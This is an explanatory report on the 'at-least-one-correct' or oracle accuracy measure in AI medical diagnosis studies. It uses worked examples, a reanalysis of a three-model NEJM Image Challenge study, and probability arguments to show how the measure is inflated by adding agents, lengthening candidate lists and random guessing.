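# Scoring collaborative diagnosis by whether at least one agent is correct

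## What the measure counts

Researchers who test AI on medical diagnosis usually give a system a written account of a patient and compare its answer with the patient's actual disease. When several systems answer, or a system and a physician, the researchers must also decide how to combine the answers into one score. Some count a case as a success if any answer is right. The share of cases that succeed under this rule is called the at-least-one-correct rate, oracle accuracy or union accuracy. For example, Sheng, Shen and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge* that at least one of three language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) was correct in 96.3% of 272 published cases. This rate can be much higher than the accuracy of a team that must settle on a single diagnosis.

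### Cases, agents and reference diagnoses

Each test case pairs a description of a patient with a reference diagnosis, which the study treats as true. Many cases come from medical journals. *AgentClinic*, a set of test problems for AI systems that play the doctor, includes 120 diagnostic challenges from the New England Journal of Medicine, each with a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. The journal's readers choose from a list of options, but the models in AgentClinic had to name the disease without one, which makes a lucky guess less likely.

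A study that has a reference diagnosis still needs a rule for what counts as a match. In *MeDxAgent*, Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) collected 4,421 cases from five public datasets and used a language model to grade the answers. Synonyms and more specific forms of the disease, such as malignant melanoma for melanoma, counted as correct, while more general terms counted as wrong. For the 546 cases with more than one accepted label, matching any one of them was enough.

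An agent is any source of a diagnosis: a language model, a physician, or one of several roles that a single model plays. The system that Sanghvi and colleagues built contains ten such roles, nine specialists and a general physician, and each proposes its own candidate diagnoses. (They also use the word "agent" for the programs that play the patient and grade the answer. Neither offers a diagnosis, so neither is an agent for the purpose of scoring.)

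When an agent gives a ranked list of k candidate diagnoses, top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis appears anywhere on the list. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* found that GPT-4 ranked the right disease first in 54.6% of 392 case reports and included it in the top ten in 86.7%. Top-k accuracy is in effect an at-least-one-correct rate for a single agent, with the entries on its list treated as separate agents' answers.

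### Ten invented cases

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each diagnose the same ten patients. A physician then reads all three answers and makes the final diagnosis. A dash marks a wrong answer or a failed case.

| Case | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | At least one right | Majority right | Physician's final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | yes | yes | right |
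| 2 | right | right | right | yes | yes | right |
| 3 | right | right | right | yes | yes | right |
| 4 | right | right | – | yes | yes | right |
| 5 | right | right | – | yes | yes | right |
| 6 | right | – | right | yes | yes | – |
| 7 | right | – | – | yes | – | right |
| 8 | – | right | – | yes | – | right |
| 9 | – | – | right | yes | – | – |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **7** | **6** | **5** | **9** | **6** | **7** |

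Single-agent accuracy is the share of cases that one agent gets right when used alone on every case, so it is 70% for A, 60% for B and 50% for C. The at-least-one-correct rate is 90%. The quickest way to compute it is to count the failures:

at-least-one-correct rate = 1 − (cases in which every agent is wrong ÷ all cases) = 1 − 1/10.

The 90% is the score that an oracle would get, an imaginary chooser who always picks a correct answer when any agent has given one. The oracle gap is that score minus the accuracy of the best single agent, here 90% minus 70%, or 20 percentage points. The whole gap comes from the split cases (cases 4 to 9), where some agents are right and others wrong. In cases 1 to 3 every agent is right and in case 10 every agent is wrong, so the choice of agent makes no difference. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026), a study of how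 to choose among several trained models, calls the corresponding set of problems the disagreement set.

A majority vote outputs the diagnosis that more than half of the agents gave. It is right in six cases, one fewer than agent A alone. In cases 7, 8 and 9, only one agent is right. If the other two name the same wrong disease, that disease wins the vote, and if they name different ones, no diagnosis has a majority. The vote fails either way, but the case counts as a success under the at-least-one-correct rule.

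Team accuracy is the share of cases in which the team's single final diagnosis is correct. In the table, majority vote gives a team accuracy of 60%. When a physician sees the AI output and makes the final diagnosis, team accuracy is called physician-assisted accuracy, which is 70% in the table. The invented physician sides with the only correct agent in cases 7 and 8, but rejects the correct diagnosis given by two agents in case 6.

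Whether 70% is a good result depends on what it is compared with. If the physician would have got five cases right unaided, the AI helped her. But she still did no better than agent A alone, so the team lacks complementarity. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) defines complementarity, for a human working with one AI, as the team being more accurate than either acting alone.

The oracle's nine cases are also the most anybody can get right by choosing among the answers already given. A physician who reads three wrong answers in case 10 may think of a fourth disease and be right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) allows for this in its definition of a team's output, which need not match what either the human or the AI first proposed.

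### Why the measure needs the answer key

For example, a patient might have swollen lymph nodes in the chest, which agent A attributes to sarcoidosis, agent B to tuberculosis and agent C to lymphoma. If a biopsy later shows any of these three diseases, the case counts as a success because one agent was correct. The score does not depend on which diagnosis a doctor would have acted on.

Before the biopsy, the doctor has three proposed diagnoses that call for three different treatments. The answers do not show which agent is right, or whether any is, because three wrong agents can also disagree, and they can agree on a wrong disease. Cakiroglu and colleagues write that a deployed system "must choose without knowing which policy will succeed", where a policy is their term for one trained model's way of answering. By definition, the oracle uses the reference diagnosis, which the doctor does not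 yet have, so its score does not describe a procedure that a clinic could adopt.

The at-least-one-correct rate is still useful to someone designing such a procedure. In the table, a perfect method of choosing among the agents would diagnose two more cases correctly than agent A. If the rate had been 70%, equal to A's accuracy, no method of choosing could have improved on A, and the designer would do better to look for different agents.

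### Two senses of "reference standard"

In clinical research, *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reports on diagnostic tests (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition, such as a biopsy or a laboratory culture. The best available method can still be wrong, and the checklist reserves the term "gold standard" for one that is free of error. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* concludes that when nobody can determine the disease with certainty, a study can measure only how well the test and the reference standard agree.

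Reporting guidelines do not fully close that gap. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that detects inflammation around the roots of teeth, notes that the guidelines in its field require authors to describe how they established the truth. None of them requires that the truth come from something other than the image under test. A study could meet every requirement with a reference that is only a second reading of the same X-ray.

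"Standard" can also mean the rule a study uses to define success, such as the at-least-one-correct rate, majority vote or physician-assisted accuracy. All the totals in the ten-case table use the same reference diagnoses and the same answers from A, B and C. The totals of nine, six and seven differ because the success rules differ. Since the success rule is separate from the reference diagnoses, making it stricter would not correct a mistaken biopsy. The nine would also not be a team accuracy even if every biopsy were correct.

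### Where the measure comes from

The idea predates AI diagnosis. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon built it into a model of group problem-solving in the 1950s, and it later became routine in research on combining classifiers, programs that assign an item to one of a fixed set of classes. Shipp and Kuncheva (2002), in *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*, compared nine ways of merging classifiers' outputs. They added a tenth, the Oracle, which is right whenever at least one classifier is right. They described it as an abstraction and used it only as a possible upper limit on the accuracy of the other nine.

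Later work has kept the definition and the caution. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) studies how to guess a writer's first language from text they wrote in another language. It computes the oracle's score as one minus the probability that all classifiers are incorrect, and warns that lucky guesses can inflate that score. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), which studies voting among language models, says its oracle "is not a real aggregator".

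In code generation the same count goes by the name pass@k: a model writes k programs for a problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of them works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure over from earlier work and applied it to 164 programming problems, each with a set of unit tests, small automatic checks that run the program and inspect the result. Because a single draw of k programs gives a noisy figure, they generated a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and computed

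pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all failures. With ten programs of which three work, a random pair contains no working program in 21 of 45 possible draws, so pass@2 is 24/45, or about 53%.

Chen and colleagues wrote that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best attempt. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Without the oracle, submitting the attempt to which Codex-S assigned the highest average probability solved 44.5%.

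The 77.5% is still a real result for a programmer who has the tests, because the computer can run all 100 programs and keep one that passes. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems that any attempt solves, from precision, the ability to find the correct attempt among the others. On a set of real software faults with automatic tests, 250 attempts per fault raised the share that one model repaired from 15.9% to 56%, and the tests identified the correct repairs.

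Their mathematics problems had no such tests, so the researchers could compute coverage only by comparing every attempt with the known answer, as a grader of diagnoses does. A small model's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts per problem to 98.44% at 10,000. The researchers then tried to select a final answer without using the known answers, by majority vote and by reward models, which are models trained to score answers. The method that improved more went from 40.50% to 41.41% correct. Nearly every problem had at least one correct attempt, but the selection methods failed to choose a correct answer more than half the time.

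Diagnosis resembles the mathematics problems more than the software faults, because no program can automatically check whether a proposed disease is the right one. A biopsy or a culture comes closest, but such tests take time and some carry risks, so a doctor cannot order one for every disease the agents propose. The tests can also be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that language models in general can try again if a checker rejects a correct answer, but that further attempts do not help if it accepts a wrong one, because nothing distinguishes the false pass from a true one. Asking more models to judge the candidates may not solve this problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises against assuming that majority votes among such judges converge to the truth.

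### Another meaning of "oracle"

Some papers on diagnosis use "oracle" differently, for a model that receives the complete case file. Sanghvi and colleagues simulate a consultation in which an AI doctor may ask up to 20 questions and a simulated patient answers only from the file. Their oracle gets the whole file at the start. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the simplest version of the doctor was right in 47.1% of cases, the full system in 57.4% and the oracle in 66.8%. They write that the full system closes 52.3% of the gap between the simplest version and the oracle, meaning the accuracy lost by having to gather the information through questions.

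This oracle commits to a diagnosis like any other agent and has no access to the reference diagnosis, so its 66.8% is a single-agent accuracy. It is also not a strict upper limit, since on the 200 cases from the CRAFT-MD dataset, the system that had to ask questions scored 66.5% and the oracle with the full file scored 65.5%. An oracle that picks from the agents' own answers can never score below a rule that chooses among the same answers.

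## Studies that report how often any model was right

To calculate an at-least-one-correct rate, researchers usually give the same published cases to several models separately, grade each model's answers, and then count the cases in which all, some or none of the models were right. They don't show a model's answers to the other models or to any physician. Calculating the rate takes almost no extra work because they have already graded the answers.

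### The 272 image cases

The 96.3% that Sheng and colleagues reported comes from this design. Their cases are from the NEJM Image Challenge, a weekly online quiz run by the New England Journal of Medicine. Readers see a medical image, often with a short description of the patient, and choose one of five answers. Sheng and colleagues used 272 cases published between June 2009 and March 2025 that had both an image and text. They excluded cases that triggered a content warning during testing.

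The study tested Claude 3.7 from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Doubao from ByteDance through the companies' public websites. Each model answered every case once from the image alone and once from the image and text. With both, Claude 3.7 was right in 89.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 88.6% and Doubao in 71.0%. These models date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what later models can do. The cases are also easier to read than everyday ones. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* tests four newer models on 200 cases from the same quiz and cautions that the quiz's high-quality images lack the noise and artifacts of routine scans.

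At least one model was right in 262 cases, including 171 in which all three were right, and none was right in the other 10. Only the 262 appears in the abstract, as "96.3% of cases" in the last sentence of the results. It is a secondary finding, and the paper's conclusions are based on the accuracy of the individual models and on how little the models' successes matched the physicians'.

### What a majority vote would have scored

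In their methods section, Sheng and colleagues planned to evaluate the three models together by majority vote, but their results section gives no score for the vote. The score follows from the numbers they did publish. The three accuracies correspond to 242, 241 and 193 correct answers, or 676 in all. The 171 cases that every model got right account for 513 of these. That leaves 163 correct answers for the 91 split cases. If exactly two models were right in x cases and exactly one in y cases, then

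x + y = 91

2x + y = 163

so x is 72 and y is 19. Two models that are both right on a multiple-choice question must have chosen the same option, so the majority vote is right in 171 + 72 = 243 cases.

| Rule for counting a case as a success | Cases (of 272) | Share | Reported or derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 171 | 62.9% | reported |
| Doubao right | 193 | 71.0% | reported as a percentage |
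| GPT-4o right | 241 | 88.6% | reported as a percentage |
| Claude 3.7 right | 242 | 89.0% | reported as a percentage |
| Majority of the models right | 243 | 89.3% | derived |
| At least one model right | 262 | 96.3% | reported |

The vote gets one more case right than Claude 3.7 alone, which is too small a difference to show that voting helped. The at-least-one-correct rule counts 20 more cases as correct than Claude 3.7 alone. It exceeds the vote by the 19 cases in which one model was right and the other two were wrong. To match it, a doctor reading the three answers would have to side with the lone model in all 19 of those cases and with the pair in the 72 cases where the pair was right. If the two wrong models chose the same option, a case from the 19 would show the same two-to-one split as a case from the 72.

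The count can rise even without a second model. Adding the text to the image corrected Claude's answer in 120 cases but made it wrong in 6. If a case counted as a success whenever either of Claude's two answers was right, Claude's total would rise from 242 to 248, or 91.2%. GPT-4o, which lost 8 correct answers when it received the text, would go from 241 to 249.

In one case, both models changed a correct answer to a wrong one. From a brain scan and a microscope image, both correctly chose nocardiosis, a bacterial infection. After they were given text describing an elderly patient with a weakened immune system, both switched to listeriosis, a different bacterial infection. A doctor who saw both rounds of answers would have seen the right diagnosis, but also a newer, conflicting one based on more information.

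### The physicians in the comparison

Sheng and colleagues compared the models with the quiz's own respondents, who gave about 16.4 million answers to the 272 cases. They describe the respondents as physicians, although anyone can open the quiz without logging in. On average, 50.1% of respondents chose the correct answer to a case. The abstract instead reports 46.7% for the "physician majority vote", which is the share of cases (127 of 272) in which at least half of the respondents were right.

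That test is hard to pass when a question has five options. Suppose 45% of respondents choose the correct answer and no other option gets more than 20%. The correct answer is the most popular by a wide margin, but the case still counts as a failure for the physicians.

Kaczmarczyk, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics*, scored respondents on 945 cases from the same quiz. The average share of correct answers was 49.4%, almost the same as in the later study, but the crowd's vote was right in 90.8% of cases, compared with 46.7%. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues must have counted the most popular answer as the crowd's choice, because in half of their cases no more than 49% of respondents were right. Since individual respondents were about equally accurate in the two studies, most of the difference between the crowd scores comes from the voting rule. If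 the most popular answer had also counted as the crowd's choice in the 272 cases, that crowd would probably have scored about as well as Claude 3.7.

Other human baselines are also well above 46.7%. *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 1,426 questions from the medical website Medscape, and the respondents' majority vote was right on 85.0% of them. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* tested physicians directly on 207 cases from the NEJM quiz. The physicians scored 77.8% and the model scored 81.6%.

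Sheng and colleagues call the 90.8% an idealized scenario that clinical practice cannot attain, because individual physicians make the diagnoses there. The objection is fair, since no hospital can poll tens of thousands of people about a patient. But it applies equally to their own 46.7%, which also describes a crowd, and to the 96.3%, because no individual in the study made all 262 correct choices. The figure closest to an individual's accuracy is the 50.1%.

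How the physicians' answers are combined also affects how much they seem to add. When Sheng and colleagues included the physician majority as a fourth source, the number of cases that every source got wrong fell from ten to nine. Fewer than half of the respondents were right in those nine cases, but in some of them the correct answer could still have been the most popular. Using the most popular answer instead of the majority might therefore have reduced the number by more than one.

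### Physicians paired with one model

The study does not report an "either physician or AI" rate, but it can also be calculated from the study's data. Claude 3.7 and the physician majority were both right in 119 cases. Only Claude was right in 123, only the physician majority in 8, and neither in 22. At least one of the two was therefore right in 250 of the 272 cases (91.9%), 8 more than the 242 Claude got right.

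Sheng and colleagues focus on how rarely the two models agreed. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They conclude from the low kappa and the models' high accuracy that the models use "fundamentally different diagnostic reasoning processes".

The kappa is weak evidence for that. Claude and the physician majority were both right or both wrong in 141 cases, or 51.8%. Two unrelated sources with the same accuracies would agree in 47.4% of cases, so

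kappa = (51.8 − 47.4) / (100 − 47.4) ≈ 0.08.

Even if Claude had been right in every case that the physicians got right, leaving them nothing to add, the two would have agreed in 157 cases (57.7%) and kappa would have been only about 0.20. That is the highest value possible when one source is right in 89.0% of cases and the other in 46.7%. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore reflects the difference in scores, which the 50% rule makes larger. The 8 cases that only the physicians got right are better evidence of what a person might contribute.

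Even those 8 cases do not show what would happen if physicians used the model. The respondents answered the quiz without seeing the models' answers, so they had no chance to accept a correct suggestion or reject a wrong one. Sheng and colleagues write in their limitations that they "cannot assess optimal AI-physician collaboration potential". They nevertheless suggest in the abstract that the models may serve as "valuable diagnostic assistants", for which the study has no direct evidence.

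### Could the models have known the answers?

The quiz's answers are public, so the models may have seen some of the cases in training. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. But another preprint of the same study, *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Physicians for Medical Diagnosis*, compares each model's performance on cases published before and after its training data ends, and finds no sign that the models did worse on the later ones.

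That check is useful, but it probably relies on few cases. The 272 cases cover almost 16 years, an average of about 17 a year, and the newest are from March 2025. Only a small number can be more recent than the training data of models already available in early 2025. Memorized answers would raise both the individual models' accuracy and the at-least-one-correct rate.

Refusals are another reason to read the scores with care. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues found that GPT-4 Vision Preview, an earlier OpenAI model, answered only 76% of their 945 cases, and they counted the rest as wrong. Sheng and colleagues left out cases with content warnings, which may have avoided some refusals, but a hospital could not exclude patients because a model refused to process their images.

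### Other studies with overlapping answers

Other studies include the data needed to calculate an at-least-one-correct rate but don't emphasize it. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Dermatological Diagnosis* lists the top diagnosis that ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave for each of 15 rare skin cases, so readers can count the overlaps. In the first seven cases, ChatGPT and Claude were each right five times and Gemini four times, if a specific form of skin tuberculosis counts as a match for skin tuberculosis.

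At least one model was right in six of the seven cases. At least two were right in each of those six, so a majority vote would also have scored six. In the remaining case, a rare blood cancer that had appeared in the skin, the models gave three different diagnoses, all wrong. Seven cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the at-least-one-correct rate can equal the majority's score.

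*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* gives the fullest count of physicians and models together, using ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians had listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed.

For the model with the fewest misses, this means that adding a physician would raise the share of cases in which at least one of the two listed the right disease from 66% to between 76% and 79%. The paper infers from the overlap that people and models make different kinds of errors, and uses this to explain its main result, that groups of physicians and models were more accurate than groups of either alone. This is stronger evidence than a low kappa because it counts how often one side had the answer that the other lacked.

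*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also reports cases in which a physician's diagnosis earned a low grade while the model was right, and others in which the physician was entirely correct while the model's ten candidates did not include the disease. The paper mentions these cases in passing, as exceptions. Physicians' grades and the models' top-10 accuracy generally tended to rise and fall together (a rank correlation of 0.565, where 1 would mean an identical ordering), so cases that were hard for one were often hard for the other.

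*The Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skeletal Dysplasias in Pediatric Patients* compared ChatGPT and DeepSeek on inherited bone disorders. The two models rarely disagreed, and neither was systematically better when they did. The paper suggests that one well-calibrated model may be enough in many situations, and that running several may bring little benefit unless their designs or training differ. When two models almost always give the same answer, the rate at which at least one is correct can be only slightly higher than the accuracy of the better model.

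*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* scored a group of models by a stricter rule than whether any model was right. It counted a medical question as correct for the group only if at least half of the models answered it correctly. By this rule, the group got 85 of 90 questions right (94.4%), compared with 85.6% for physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Coverage of a single agent's list

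Some diagnostic studies report a "coverage" rate, which is easy to confuse with the at-least-one-correct rate of several agents. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, tested seven models and 22 gastroenterologists on 67 difficult cases with digestive symptoms from Chinese medical casebooks. They excluded any cases they could find online. Each model and physician gave several possible diagnoses and named the most likely one.

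Accuracy in this study is the share of answers in which the most likely diagnosis was right or mostly right. Coverage is the share in which the list of possible diagnoses included the correct diagnosis or an "instructive" one, so it is somewhat looser than top-k accuracy. Both measures score one agent at a time. Yang and colleagues gave each model every case four times, but they averaged the results of the four rounds rather than counting a case as covered if any round succeeded.

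Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest coverage, 76.1%, but its accuracy was 48.9%. So in more than a quarter of its answers, the list included a correct or instructive diagnosis but the model's first choice was wrong. The gastroenterologists averaged 29.5% coverage and 24.3% accuracy. Their two scores are closer together partly because their lists were shorter, averaging 1.4 diagnoses to Claude's 5.6.

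The choice of measure can change who ranks first. On the 25 cases that turned out to be digestive diseases, Claude had higher coverage than the best gastroenterologist (73.0% versus 68.0%) but lower accuracy (45.0% versus 64.0%). With so few cases, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

Yang and colleagues defend coverage by arguing that doctors facing a difficult case need a range of possibilities to consider. That is a reasonable use for a list, and coverage suits it. But coverage does not show whether a gastroenterologist reading Claude's list would have recognized the right diagnosis, and they note that their study did not address collaboration between people and AI.

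Comparing one agent's coverage with another's accuracy can hide a large difference in ability. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, the weaker model, LLaMA2, included a correct diagnosis among its ten candidates in 214 of 392 cases, and GPT-4 ranked a correct diagnosis first in the same number of cases.

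## Why the score rises with more agents, longer lists and luck

Researchers can raise a study's at-least-one-correct rate without improving any agent. They can add agents, let each agent name more diseases, or ask the same agent the same question again. Each change produces more answers, and only one has to be correct. The gains can be calculated with basic probability, and they are large compared with the differences that studies report.

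### Independent agents

Agents are independent if one agent's success on a case does not change the chance that another succeeds. A case fails under the at-least-one-correct rule only when every agent is wrong. For independent agents, the chance of that is the product of their error rates. If k agents have accuracies a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, then

at-least-one-correct rate = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₖ).

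Three independent agents that are each right 60% of the time would score 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. Ten independent agents that are each right only 20% of the time would score 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89.3%, slightly higher than the 89.0% that Claude 3.7 reached alone on the NEJM quiz.

Real agents are rarely independent, and their accuracies then determine only a range:

accuracy of the best agent ≤ at-least-one-correct rate ≤ the smaller of 1 and a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ.

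The lower limit holds because every case that the best agent gets right is a success. The upper limit holds because adding up the accuracies counts each success once for every agent that was right. Ten agents at 20% can therefore have any rate from 20%, if they are all right on the same cases, to 100%. In the ten invented cases at the start of this report, agents A, B and C had accuracies of 70%, 60% and 50%. If the agents had been independent, the expected rate would have been 94%. The actual rate was 90%.

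The rate can also exceed the independent value if agents tend to succeed where others fail. In *DIANOIA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to achieve this in a system for mathematics, programming and similar tasks. They give the models that propose answers different roles: one looks for the shortest solution, one checks every step and one tries unconventional methods. They use the formula for independent, equally accurate agents as a baseline and prove that a guaranteed minimum for the rate rises when the agents' successes are negatively correlated.

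Adding an agent can raise the rate but never lower it, however bad the agent is, because a case with one correct answer remains a success whatever the other agents answer. Suppose a fourth agent, D, had been right only in case 10 of the invented cases. D's accuracy would be 10%, but the rate would rise from 90% to 100%. The physician would also have nine more wrong diagnoses to read, which the rate does not reflect.

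Researchers can even build a group of agents so that it is guaranteed a perfect score. *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018) discusses a method of generating classifiers that guarantees an oracle accuracy of 100% on the training data. It warns that methods for choosing among the classifiers may still fail to pick a competent one, even though the group is certain to contain one.

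### Agents that know nothing

Suppose a study asks whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia, and 30 of them do. One program answers yes for everybody and is right 30% of the time. Another answers no for everybody and is right 70% of the time. Neither uses any information about the patients, but for each patient one of the two is right, so the at-least-one-correct rate is 100% and the oracle gap is 30 percentage points. On a quiz with five options per question, five programs that each always pick a different letter would also have an at-least-one-correct rate of 100%.

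*A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) describes five simple trained classifiers that sort points into two classes. The best was right 53.5% of the time and the others about 50%, so none was much better than a coin toss. At least one of the five was right on 99.5% of the test points. Five independent coin tosses would reach 96.9%, so these classifiers did somewhat better than independent ones because they were wrong on different points.

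Programs that guess at random need no such arrangement. If a question has m options and k agents guess independently, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ.

| Options per question | 1 guesser | 3 guessers | 5 guessers | 10 guessers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 87.5% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 48.8% | 67.2% | 89.3% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

Sheng and colleagues reported a score of 96.3% for three models on a quiz with five options per question. Three random guessers would score 48.8%, but Claude's score alone, 89.0%, is a more useful baseline. Claude missed 30 of the 272 cases, and GPT-4o or Doubao was correct in 20 of those. Two random guessers would be expected to get at least one correct answer in 36% of the 30, or about 11 cases, which would raise the rate to 92.9%. Guessing would therefore have produced more than half of the increase from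 adding the two models.

With enough agents, the rate hardly distinguishes knowledge from guessing. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions, or about 1.3%, so at least one was right on about 98.7%. If 37 models guessed at random on ten-option questions, at least one would be right about 98% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁷).

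The formula does not apply when agents write a diagnosis in their own words, because there is no fixed number of options. Guessing is much harder in that case, but agents can still succeed without examining anyone. If ten diseases account for 70% of a clinic's patients, and ten programs each always name a different one of those diseases, at least one program will be correct for 70% of patients.

### Longer lists

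Each entry on a list of candidate diagnoses acts like an extra agent, as with top-k accuracy. When a study combines the lists of k agents that each name r diseases, the oracle can select from up to k × r candidates.

For example, Kurokawa, Ohizumi and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic performances of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, asked each of two models for a primary diagnosis and two alternatives in 322 radiology quiz cases. Pooling the two models' lists and counting a case as a success if the right disease appeared anywhere would allow up to six different diagnoses per case.

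The independence formula also works for lists if each agent's top-r accuracy replaces its accuracy. If three independent agents each have the right first choice 60% of the time, at least one will be right 93.6% of the time. If each agent's top three choices include the right disease 80% of the time, the score rises to 99.2% (1 − 0.2³). Longer lists also raise the score from guessing. When three agents each pick two of five options at random, at least one includes the right option 78.4% of the time (1 − 0.6³), compared with 48.8% when each picks one.

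In practice, the lists overlap. Two agents that list tuberculosis will probably both list sarcoidosis too, so six entries may include only three or four different diseases. This overlap makes the rate lower than the formula gives, but it also makes the pooled list shorter and easier for a doctor to check.

### Shared mistakes

Sheng and colleagues' results show that real models' errors can be far from independent. Their three models had error rates of 11.0%, 11.4% and 29.0%. If the errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong in 0.36% of cases, or about one case in 272, and the at-least-one-correct rate would have been 99.6%. In fact, all three were wrong in ten cases, and the rate was 96.3%.

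A score of 96.3% means ten times as many cases in which every model is wrong as a score of 99.6%. The difference is also large for someone who uses Claude and wants a second opinion. The other two models were both wrong in ten of the 30 cases that Claude missed, compared with the one case expected if the models' errors were independent.

One reason is that some cases are harder than others for every agent. Suppose half the cases are easy, with each agent right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with each agent right 30% of the time. Each agent's overall accuracy is 60%, as in the first example. Even if the agents are independent within each group, three of them will all fail on 0.1% of the easy cases and 34.3% of the hard ones. At least one agent is therefore correct in 82.8% of all cases, rather than 93.6%. Whenever agents find the same cases hard, this variation in difficulty lowers the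 rate.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, considers an extreme version, in which a fraction π of cases defeats every agent. On the other cases the agents err independently, each with probability α. The share of cases on which all k agents fail is then

π + (1 − π)αᵏ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as k grows, but the first does not, so adding agents cannot raise the at-least-one-correct rate above 1 − π. Fitting this formula to Sheng and colleagues' figures, with a separate α for each model, gives a π of about 3.5%. If that were accurate, adding models of the same kind could not raise the rate above about 96.5%. The fit is rough, since it implies that all three models would be right in about 163 cases, when they were actually right in 171.

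Chen shows that the rate for three or more agents cannot be estimated from how strongly pairs of agents' errors are correlated, which is the figure researchers often report. The table illustrates why with two different groups of three agents, listing which agents are wrong in each of four cases.

| Case | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
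| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, each agent is right half the time, and any two agents are both wrong in exactly one case out of four, as independent agents would be on average. Comparing pairs of agents therefore cannot distinguish the groups, even though at least one agent is correct in 75% of cases in the first group and 100% in the second.

Chen measured the size of the problem using 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics questions. The best model answered 83.6% of them correctly, and at least one model was correct on 94.8%. All 67 failed on the remaining 17 questions (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1%. Its predictions were accurate for pairs of models but became steadily worse as the number of models grew. Because there were only 17 such failures, the true share could plausibly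 be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

The answer format also made a large difference. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. At least one model was right on every question when options were given, but every model was wrong on ten questions (12.7%) when they were removed, and the models' average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. A panel of five models graded the free answers, so some of the failures may be grading errors. But one would expect guessing to have this effect, since 20 random guessers would all miss a four-option question only 0.3% of the time.

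The 96.3% rate comes from a multiple-choice quiz with five options. It would probably have been lower if Sheng and colleagues had made the models name the disease themselves, as the AgentClinic researchers did.

Models also tend to make the same mistake when they fail. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Pairs drawn from 71 models on one public leaderboard gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

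These percentages suggest that the models' errors have common causes, and that combining the best available models may add less than one would expect from models with different makers. The at-least-one-correct rate depends on how often both models are wrong, which these percentages do not measure.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of legal questions correctly, and that at least one model was right on 98.4%. The other 14 models together added about as much as a single model with 83% accuracy would have, if its errors were independent of the best model's. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%.

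### Repeated attempts and luck

So far each agent has given one answer per case. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so repeated attempts by the same model also give the oracle more answers to pick from, as with pass@k.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that if a model has any chance at all of answering a question correctly, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds approaches 100% as k grows. In one of their tests, the answers to a set of probability problems took only 30 different values. A model that was often wrong solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but guessing at random among those values would have done the same.

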